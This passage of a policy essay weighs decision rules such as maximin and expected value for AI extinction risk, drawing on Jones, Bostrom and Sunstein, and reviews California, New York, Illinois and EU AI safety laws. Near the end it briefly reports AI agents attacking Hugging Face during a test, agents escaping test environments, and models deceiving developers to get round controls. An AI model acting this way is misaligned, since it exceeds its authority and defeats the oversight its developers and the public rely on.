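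Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient above 1, which most estimates from individual behaviour support. But they warn that a coefficient estimated from how people spread their spending over time may not describe how humanity should treat extinction. They also point out that the people who decide, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be far less averse to existential risk than the public, or may feel forced to act by their competitors.

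The discount rate matters too. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because a year that far away counts for only about 0.3% as much as a year now. Few people who worry about human survival would agree to this.

### Longer lives

Extra wealth is worth less the richer a person is, but surviving an illness is worth about as much to a rich person as surviving an AI catastrophe. The tolerable risk in Jones's model therefore rises sharply when AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a coefficient of 2, the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

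In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, if *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

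The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in other calculations, lowers the 97% to about 44%. He also observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged.

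Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. A critic in the online discussion of the paper complained that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people would still quote it as a case for speed. The reply was that counting only existing people might be one component of a fuller moral view. Age alone does not determine people's opinions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström, who is 58, wonders whether AI will kill him before he is 65, and he finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent.

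Caring about future generations does not necessarily lower the acceptable risk. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. That calculation treats a second century of life for one person as equal to a first century for someone else, and a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ and could imply a lower acceptable risk.

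For AI policy, it matters more how much of the medical progress depends on the dangerous system. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Medical progress without the dangerous system should weaken it too. Bostrom thinks anti-ageing treatments could come from specialised AI or ordinary research, in which case it might make sense to wait decades for a safer superintelligence. A restriction that exempts specialised medical systems may therefore forfeit much less than the 97% figure suggests.

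### Comparing the limits with a probability

To use any of these limits, an official needs a probability of extinction to compare with them, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. A range is enough if it lies wholly on one side of the limit. The superforecasters' upper quartile of 1% is below every limit in Jones's table, so an official who took it as a ceiling would accept the gamble. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%, which includes several of Jones's limits. At a coefficient of 2, that range would not settle the decision unless AI also lengthened lives. Under Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, the limit is 0.28%, below even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, so an official who believed the superforecasters, the less worried group, should still refuse the gamble.

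An official who knows nothing about the probability of catastrophe can still learn from the models what the decision depends on. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich people richer can fairly say that the condition is close to being met, but someone who expects it to double lifespans can't.

### Paying for safety without giving up the technology

Society might also reduce the danger and keep most of the benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

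In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. If each life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at that value per life, cutting everyone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth a great deal.

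Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In the main example, for instance, the best level would be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

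Jones had to assume how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction, because nobody knows. The value he puts on the lives at stake is much less speculative, since American agencies use similar figures for ordinary safety rules. Shulman and Thornley argue on similar grounds in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Spending on safety research comes closer than a ban to meeting the low-stakes-gain condition, because people can still have the technology. But 15.8% of output is far from trivial, and the condition would clearly fail for a poor country asked to pay it.

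### Disasters that restriction might cause

A defender of maximin can accept lost income and slower medical progress as the lesser evil. The objection that restricting AI could itself end in catastrophe is harder to answer. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could protect us against new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. He also thinks existential risk from other technologies will probably grow if we do without it.

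Pandemics are a credible threat. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, and a worse disease could kill many times more. But a restriction on AI would cause extinction this way only if a pathogen could kill everyone, the AI systems still allowed couldn't stop it, and the restricted one would have. Each step is possible, but the sequence is no better supported than extinction through loss of control. AI could also make such a pathogen more likely. Jones describes the danger that a data centre full of expert biochemical AI might invent a virus ten times as deadly and virulent as smallpox. Restricting AI could therefore raise or lower the risk of a terrible pandemic, depending on whether defenders or attackers would have made better use of it.

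The other feared disaster is that a less careful rival builds the system first. The rival might lose control of its AI and everyone would die, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate other countries.

If the rival's AI would kill everyone, restricting AI at home does not make the outcome worse. The stronger objection to restriction is that the careful country may lose its chance to develop a safe system first and use it for protection. That loss is serious only if the country is in fact more careful and would have finished in time. Racing leaves less time for testing, so a country that acts on this argument may become less careful than the argument assumes. Its rival can also use the same argument, and if each goes ahead because it distrusts the other, both will be less careful than they intended.

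Domination would be a different kind of catastrophe, and it is fairly credible if AI gives the leader a growing advantage. Growiec and Prettner expect power to become concentrated because software, unlike a human brain, can be copied at almost no cost and run on all the available hardware. However, they are describing one AI system overtaking the others, and the country that built it may not benefit. Most people would probably still prefer foreign domination to extinction, since the victims survive and their descendants might recover, but some would not, particularly if the domination were permanent and brutal.

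### Whether maximin still gives an answer

Maximin avoids the paralysis of the strong precautionary principle when officials can rank the worst cases. If the worst result of restriction is a pandemic that kills a billion people or a long foreign tyranny, and the worst result of permission is extinction, maximin favours restriction. It would do so even if the pandemic were nearly certain and extinction extremely unlikely, so officials have good reason not to follow it here without some idea of the probabilities.

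The rule is much less stable when both options could end in extinction. The table below adds a rival to the invented example. If the system is dangerous and the rival releases a similar one anyway, restriction results in a loss of 20 on top of the same loss of 1,000.

| | Safe | Dangerous, rivals hold back | Dangerous, a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +40 | −20 | −1,020 |

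Maximin now favours permitting the system, because its worst outcome of −1,000 is slightly better than restriction's −1,020, even though restriction would prevent nearly all the damage if rivals held back. If the loss of 1,000 represents extinction, the extra 20 may not matter because nobody would be left to bear it, in which case the two options tie. Phillips-Robins calls the precautionary principle "practically indeterminate" for extreme risks, which is true of maximin in a case like this.

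A natural repair is to break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, which are −20 for restriction and another −1,000 for permission. This rule favours restriction, but it would do so even if the rival were practically certain to go ahead. The chance that the rival holds back should surely matter. If rivals always hold back, restriction has the higher expected value when the probability of danger is above 5.8%, as in the original table. That threshold rises to about 11% if a rival goes ahead in half of the dangerous cases, and to about 43% if it does so in 90% of them. If it does so in more than 98%, restriction is never worthwhile.

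When catastrophe is possible on both sides, an official who can say something about the chances of each can still reach a decision. The possibility of catastrophe on both sides also adds to the case for a joint restriction.

### From a testing duty to an indefinite ban

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives a rough breakeven point for a delay. The table shows how much a delay would have to lower the probability of extinction to save as many of the 8 billion people now alive as would die because of it. The third column assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day of its release, which is the most generous assumption about AI. The last column assumes that it would prevent one death in a hundred.

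| Delay | Deaths worldwide in that time | Required cut in extinction risk if AI would prevent them all | Required cut if AI would prevent 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points | 0.0003 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points | 0.008 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 8 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |

These figures indicate only rough scale, because they leave out lost income, the number of years each person would have gained, and people not yet born. But a few weeks of required testing is a modest sacrifice on almost any view of AI's benefits. Bostrom, who emphasizes the harm of delay more than most, often finds it best to pause for months or a few years once the first capable system exists, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause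 could do more harm than good.

A testing duty that costs little therefore comes close to meeting Rawls's condition and easily meets Gardiner's looser version, though imperfect tests still count for nothing under strict maximin. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, would oppose going much further. She argues that regulators cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, that some harm is inevitable as society learns, and that insurance and redress afterwards would discourage innovation less. Her approach is reasonable for losses that people can recover from, but it can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

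An indefinite ban on advanced AI is much harder to reconcile with the condition. If AI could greatly extend healthy life, a ban would deny this to everyone now alive, and we could hardly expect them to care little about that loss. Supporters would have to argue that the benefits are unrealistic, that safer systems could supply most of them, or that the danger outweighs them. The last claim may be true, but it is not Rawls's argument, and it requires at least a rough probability of catastrophe.

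## The conflict with the warnings against worst-case thinking

Someone who supports an indefinite ban on AI but cannot give even a rough probability of catastrophe may answer that extinction would be so terrible that the probability hardly matters. Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, reasoned similarly about nuclear terrorism in 2001. Sunstein criticised him for it but also defends a limited use of maximin, which ignores probabilities altogether. These positions are consistent only if the use of maximin he defends differs from what Cheney proposed.

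### A 1% chance treated as a certainty

Ron Suskind's *The One Per Cent Doctrine* (2006) describes Cheney's reasoning, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron retells the episode in his London Review of Books review of Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Cheney heard that Osama bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, in Kandahar. Mahmood belonged to a group that, according to a Libyan informant, had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. When Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that Mahmood had made al-Qaida the same offer, Cheney interrupted them to say that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida to get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

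He was right that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack deserves a serious response. If a bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, and each life is valued at $6 million, a 1% chance of an attack is an expected loss of $30 billion. But treating the attack as certain would justify spending up to $3 trillion to prevent it, a hundred times as much. The error also grows with the number of threats. A government facing a hundred separate threats, each with a 1% chance, should expect about one of them to happen, but under the one-percent doctrine it would spend as if all of them were certain.

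According to Waldron, Sunstein objected mainly that the doctrine takes too little account of the costs of the response. Sunstein uses "substitute risks" for hazards that a precaution creates or increases. Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq, which was meant to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. It led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and left the United States unable to use armed force against any other similar threat. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call the war arguably the most severe recent case of overreaction, with costs orders of magnitude higher than those of the attacks. But the war is an imperfect test of the doctrine, since Waldron thinks some officials wanted it for other reasons and used the weapons as an argument the public would accept.

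The doctrine's supporters also applied it selectively. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, notes that it covered only military and terrorist threats, and that the American government did not treat catastrophic climate change as certain. If a 1% chance is enough to treat an attack as certain, it should be enough for a climate catastrophe too. But applying the doctrine consistently would not fix it, because a government that did so would soon run out of money.

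### What people pay to avoid a small risk

Sunstein had described the error behind such reasoning four years before Suskind's book appeared. In *Probability Neglect*, he wrote that it is not fully rational to treat a 1% chance of something as equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to a 99% chance. His best evidence that people do so came from a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment. Some were told it carried a chance of a $20 penalty, and others a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 when its chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

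Sunstein and Zeckhauser looked for the same effect in a realistic decision about regulation. They asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, with options from $0 to "$800 or more". Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others read a vivid description of the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and each student saw only one version.

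| Students and description | Median payment, risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Median payment, risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $25 | $100 |
| Chicago, vivid | $100 | $100 |
| Harvard, plain | $25 | $100 |
| Harvard, vivid | $200 | $100 |

With the plain description, a risk ten times as large raised the median payment fourfold. With the vivid description, the larger risk made no difference at Chicago, and at Harvard the median was higher for the smaller risk. That last result is probably noise, because the Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each and their average payments for the vivid description were close, at $212 and $250.

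Neither experiment involved a real danger, so Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked Harvard students how much they would demand to accept an actual shock. Any student who asked for less than the experimenters were willing to pay would receive that payment and face the shock. For a shock right after class, the median demand was $50 both when the shock was certain and when its chance was only 1%. The experimenters had also expected people to demand more for a shock a year later, because they would worry about it for longer, but the results did not support this. The groups were again too small to establish that probability had no effect. The average demand was about twice as high for the certain shock, which is far less than a hundredfold difference in risk should have produced, and a few extreme answers inflated the averages.

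People can neglect probability even without strong emotion. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against a risk of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and most of us have no idea what to make of such a number on its own. Hope, like fear, can also make people neglect probability. Sunstein quotes a lottery player who, told that his chance was one in 76 million, replied that it was just a number and he would win. A promise that AI will cure a dreaded disease could have the same effect.

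### Acting as if the worst will happen

Jon Elster argued that people who face uncertainty should behave as though the worst possible outcome "is bound to happen". This sounds very much like Cheney, who would also have us plan for the worst as though it were certain.

In the invented AI table, the one-percent doctrine and maximin lead to the same choice. If the chance of danger is known to be 1%, permitting the system has an expected value of 89 and restricting it has an expected value of 39.4, so a regulator using expected value permits it. A regulator following the one-percent doctrine treats the danger as certain, compares a loss of 1,000 from permitting with a loss of 20 from restricting, and restricts. A regulator following maximin also restricts, because those two losses are the worst outcomes of the two options.

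Elster's sentence is less extreme in context because he was assuming, as Cheney was not, that the options had the same best outcome. If restricting a safe system also brought the full benefit of 100, and the chance of danger were 1%, restriction would have an expected value of 98.8 and permission 89, so expected value would also favour caution.

Plain maximin is in one respect more extreme than Cheney's one-percent doctrine, since it has no minimum probability and so applies even to a danger with a one-in-a-million chance. It is more moderate in that it counts the harm a precaution would do if the threat turned out to be unreal, provided that this harm is the worst thing that could happen. Suppose that restricting a safe system would cause a loss of 1,500, because only that system could have stopped a pandemic. A regulator following the one-percent doctrine considers only what happens if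 the system is dangerous, and still restricts it. Maximin would have the regulator permit it, because the worst outcome of restriction is now worse than the worst outcome of permission.

### Unknown or merely small

Sunstein responds to the conflict by distinguishing small probabilities from unknown ones. He had already done so in *Probability Neglect*. In a footnote to his remark about 1% and 99%, he makes an exception for uncertainty and adds that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to follow maximin by focusing on the worst case. People who treat a known 1% chance as a certainty ignore information that people under uncertainty don't have.

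This is a good distinction in theory, but it does not exclude the case that gave the one-percent doctrine its name. Nobody had calculated a 1% chance that Mahmood was helping al-Qaida. Cheney's advisers were speculating about a single secret meeting, and he seems to have used "one per cent" to mean a chance too serious to ignore. The same was true of Iraq. Waldron thinks that few people who sincerely believed Saddam Hussein might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%, and that they might have said one in three or one in five. If those figures had no better basis than Cheney's, a defender of the war could claim that Knightian uncertainty applied and therefore allowed maximin.

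An official may also lack a probability only because nobody looked for one. Sunstein cites one study in which people making hypothetical business decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities, and another in which people deciding whether to buy a warranty did not mention the chance that the product would need repair. A frightened official is especially likely to skip this step, and can then sincerely report that the probability is unknown. The claim of uncertainty deserves more trust if people have seriously tried to estimate the danger and failed to agree, and for AI they have at least tried.

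### The harm done by the response

Sunstein's conditions for maximin require an official to ask what society would lose by following the rule. An official who asked this in 2001 could have acted on the report about Mahmood, because society would have lost very little by questioning him and tracing his contacts, compared with what a nuclear explosion would destroy. Invading Iraq, however, was certain to kill people whether or not the weapons existed. The question about losses separates Sunstein from Cheney more clearly than the distinction between small and unknown probabilities does. Limited precautions against an uncertain AI catastrophe can pass the same test, though very burdensome ones may not.

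The downsides of a response also have to be forecast. A government can weigh the downsides of a war conscientiously and still invade because it expects the war to be short and easy. Supporters of an AI ban may likewise underestimate the harm it would do to medicine, and opponents may exaggerate that harm.

It also matters whose gains and losses an official counts. According to Waldron, *Worst-Case Scenarios* contains a long defence of the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, based on a calculation that counted only Americans' gains and losses. Sunstein conceded that such a calculation might be morally inappropriate, but Waldron found his attention to the question sporadic at best. A country that judged AI restrictions only by their effect on itself would likewise leave out people abroad who would die in a catastrophe without having had a say in the risk, and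 those whom a ban could deprive of a cure.

Some precautions have the further benefit of relieving fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser compare this to the sound of a police horse at night, which may reassure a neighbourhood more than a patrol car, even if the car is better at catching criminals. But they insist that reducing fear cannot override every other consideration, and warn that visible precautions may remind people of the danger. Sunstein's 2024 defence of strong measures against catastrophe ends by saying that they will help us sleep better at night. This is a weak reason by the standards of his earlier work, because a useless precaution could also help us sleep.

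### Whether the threat is credible

Gardiner's plausibility threshold does not by itself distinguish maximin from the one-percent doctrine, because Cheney had a threshold too, set at 1%. It excluded very little, since nobody had to establish that a threat reached it. American officials came to suspect, for example, that al-Qaida was hiding the coordinates of its targets in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, and Waldron says the suspicion was unfounded.

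Cheney had told his advisers that the matter was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence". Gardiner's test does depend on evidence, so it would have required someone to examine the photographs before sending in the soldiers. This fits the argument for keeping options open, because an official who treats a threat as certain has no reason to keep investigating it. The test is less able to screen out threats that have some evidence behind them. Mahmood was a nuclear expert who had met bin Laden, so his case would probably pass.

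Applying maximin only above a threshold also resembles a habit that Sunstein had criticised. When people decide whether to insure against unlikely losses, they tend to treat a risk below a certain level as zero and pay nothing, but pay much more than the expected loss to cover a risk above it. Sunstein described risks as either "off-screen" or "on-screen", and counted this as a form of probability neglect. An official who ignores every danger below the threshold and applies maximin to everything above it deliberately does the same thing.

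The resemblance extends to partial protection. People will pay far more to reduce a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both reductions prevent the same expected harm. Under strict maximin, the first reduction can be worth any price and the second is worth nothing. The credibility test does not prevent these results, but Sunstein avoids them to the extent that he compares the size of gains and losses instead of following maximin strictly.

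### When the probability becomes known

The distinction between small and unknown probabilities creates a further problem. Suppose a regulator has no idea how dangerous an AI system is and restricts it under maximin. A reliable study then finds that the chance that the system is dangerous is exactly 1%. The regulator now faces an ordinary risk, uses expected value and permits the system. People lose their protection because the regulator learned more about the system, even though the system has not become any safer.

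This can be reasonable. If the chance might have been 50%, learning that it is 1% is good news, just as a patient whose scan comes back nearly clear may sensibly cancel an operation. The problem is clearer if the regulator knows in advance that the study will report 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%. Permitting the system has the higher expected value at each of these figures, so the regulator will permit it whatever the study finds. Plain maximin still requires the regulator to restrict it in the meantime, which makes no sense.

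The rule also gives people bad reasons to seek or avoid knowledge. A campaigner for restrictions would have reason to discourage research into how likely the danger is, because it might produce a low figure. A company could escape the restrictions by persuading officials to accept a probability estimate, however poorly supported.

If the regulator can put bounds on the probability, it can avoid most of the difficulty by using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares options by their lowest expected values. The last column of the table shows what happens if the regulator instead follows maximin until it knows the exact probability and then switches to expected value.

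| What the regulator knows about the chance of danger | Permit, lowest expected value | Restrict, lowest expected value | Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | Maximin until the figure is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1,000 | −20 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1% to 10% | −10 | 34 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1% to 6% | 34 | 36.4 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1% to 5% | 45 | 37 | Permit | Restrict |
| 1% to 2% | 78 | 38.8 | Permit | Restrict |
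| Exactly 1% | 89 | 39.4 | Permit | Permit |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the regulator still switches options when the top of the range falls to about 5.8%. But at that point both options have a lowest expected value of about 36.5, so being slightly above or below it makes little difference. Under the other method, the regulator keeps choosing restriction until the last moment, then switches from an option worth 39.4 to one worth 89.

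Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also cannot lead to restriction when every possible finding would favour permission. If permitting is better at every probability in the range, it is better at the probability where its expected value is lowest. That lowest value is therefore higher than restriction's expected value at the same probability, which is at least as high as restriction's lowest expected value.

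The incentives also improve. To get a restriction lifted, a company has to produce evidence that the danger cannot be above a certain level, rather than just a low estimate, and that evidence is what the public would most like to have. Campaigners also gain from research, since it might show that the danger is higher than anyone thought. But all this assumes that somebody can set an upper limit on the danger, and if that limit is only an opinion, the decision will rest on opinion too.

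### The case that alarm about AI is a cascade

Officials who have to judge whether an AI threat is credible, or estimate its maximum probability, will usually turn to experts. But the experts may have been part of a cascade, in which each person takes the others' belief as evidence or goes along with it for fear of their disapproval.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI as Normal Technology that people who study AI safety form a rather insular group, in which giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. That would be a reputational cascade. They also expect published figures to influence later ones. A forecaster with little evidence can start from the medians of a well-known tournament and adjust them slightly. The estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything, as in an informational cascade.

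They think the numbers mislead officials too, because experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an official commission expected the released radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted nuclear disaster, had come out the same month. Sunstein and Zeckhauser write that the accident ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did more damage to health. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026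 killed nobody, but it could have a similar effect on AI policy because it resembles a plot that most people already know from films.

The case against worst-case thinking has gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs, but members of a close community can also agree because they have looked at the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion. Discussing the anthrax letters of 2001, Sunstein and Zeckhauser concede that a larger conspiracy might have existed and that the country may just have been lucky. Their claim that people overreact is about a pattern across dozens of cases rather than any single one, and there have not been dozens of AI catastrophes, real or averted, to check for such a pattern.

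### The case that dismissal is a cascade

The same psychology can explain why people would dismiss a real danger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe an "unavailability bias", which leads people to underestimate a risk when they cannot recall an example of it. People on flood plains, for instance, are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, and someone who has used a chatbot every day for years without harm has many reassuring memories.

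People also play down risks they have chosen to live with, because they dislike thinking of themselves as in danger. This could easily affect engineers who build AI systems and investors who have put their savings into them. Concern for reputation can have the same effect. In a company or ministry where most people regard talk of extinction as science fiction, an employee with doubts may keep quiet, and colleagues will then take the silence for agreement. Keynes distrusted the habits of assuming that the future will resemble the past and of copying the majority, and both favour the view that AI will turn out like earlier inventions.

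Small risks that recur are especially easy to dismiss. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who heard that the chance of dying in a road accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. A regulator who approves AI systems one at a time could make the same mistake. If each of 200 releases had a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, each approval might look reasonable, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

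This explanation of dismissal is as speculative as the explanation of alarm. Both may be true in different places, since a researcher at a safety institute and a manager at a chip company work among people with quite different opinions.

### Evidence that could separate them

To limit overreaction, Sunstein and Zeckhauser proposed that an expert office check new rules with cost-benefit analysis, using the best estimates of the probabilities. That works for shark attacks because analysts can count them. For AI, people suspect that the estimates are themselves the product of a cascade, so an office that relied on them would carry any resulting errors into its analysis.

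An anonymous survey could test whether people give the same probabilities of catastrophe in private as in public. Much lower anonymous estimates from AI safety researchers would suggest pressure to sound alarmed, while much higher ones from employees of AI companies would suggest pressure to sound calm. A survey could also test how far people are copying published figures by recruiting specialists in computer security or infectious disease who have never seen those figures, giving them the technical evidence, and asking for an estimate before they discuss it with anyone.

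Researchers could also repeat the arsenic experiment with AI. Some people would read a plain account of an AI disaster and others a vivid one, and the researchers would vary the stated probability tenfold or a hundredfold. If support for restrictions depended on the description and hardly at all on the probability, the public's fear would be a poor guide to policy. A second half of the experiment should describe a medical breakthrough, since people may be just as insensitive to the odds when they are hopeful.

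As another test, each side could write down what it expects AI systems to do over the next year, such as whether agents will try to escape from a test environment, and how it would change its mind if it were wrong. People who follow evidence should sometimes revise their views, but few did in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, the participants were not simply copying one another's opinions about AI, but further debate among them is unlikely to settle which threats are credible.

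None of these tests would measure how dangerous AI is, since a belief that spread by imitation can still be true. Officials who have to decide before the results come in can at least give more weight to evidence that does not depend on opinion. For example, fear of AI does not change the messages that the agents exchanged during the July attack, but the median answer to a survey may rise because last year's median was in the news.

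## Which AI rules these principles support

Governments can require companies to report what their AI systems have done, which provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring such reports. Precautions range from these reporting requirements, the least burdensome, to a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, the most burdensome.

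### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts at about five to eight companies. The law's text, published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious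 crime if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act first set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definition is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

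The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models but sets no numerical threshold for harm. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists examples ranging from major accidents to the spread of false or discriminatory content.

In 2006, Sunstein reserved the word "catastrophic" for harms that would kill at least hundreds of thousands of people. Phillips-Robins uses a higher threshold.

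| Source | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| New York before the amendment | 100 deaths or $1 billion |
| European Union | No figure |
| Sunstein, 2006 | Hundreds of thousands of deaths |
| Phillips-Robins | Tens of millions of deaths |

Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, Sunstein's threshold is about 4,000 times the American one. Many events that meet the state definition would be large accidents of a size that insurers and safety regulators already handle in other industries. A low threshold makes sense for a reporting law, because people can learn from a small disaster how to prevent a big one. But it would make no sense for maximin, because a regulator who applied maximin to every risk of 50 serious injuries would have to ban buses.

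The state laws also include something like Gardiner's plausibility threshold. A "material" risk has to be more than fanciful, and the word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody has thought of. The EU's wording fits uncertainty less well. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Read literally, this assumes that someone can estimate the probability and leaves out harms for which it is unknown, though a company would be unlikely to escape its duties by saying it had no estimate.

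California's legislature did not offer one either. It wrote in its findings that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". This is the weak precautionary principle. The legislature also wanted developers to take care in proportion to the scale of the risks, whereas maximin does not consider proportion.

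### Disclosure and incident reports

Under all three state laws, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

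The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle supports reporting rules because society pays a little now to learn about a possible permanent loss while it can still prevent it. These rules also come close to meeting Rawls's conditions for maximin, since hardly anyone would miss the money a company spends on writing reports. The case for them depends on officials learning something useful in time, which is doubtful.

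California's definition of an incident makes this harder. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or does harm that the law classes as catastrophic, such as over $1 billion of property damage. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and they were in a test at the time, although it was a test of hacking. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the law covered the attack, which is among the most informative AI accidents so far. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them before a crash happens, and a law meant to prevent catastrophes should require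 similar reports.

The states also keep incident reports confidential. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a system escaped could help somebody repeat the escape. But other companies and outside researchers will learn less, and later, than they could.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to report serious incidents without undue delay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* gives more detail. Companies need not sign it, but regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act.

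### Audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement starts in 2028, and California and New York have no equivalent. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

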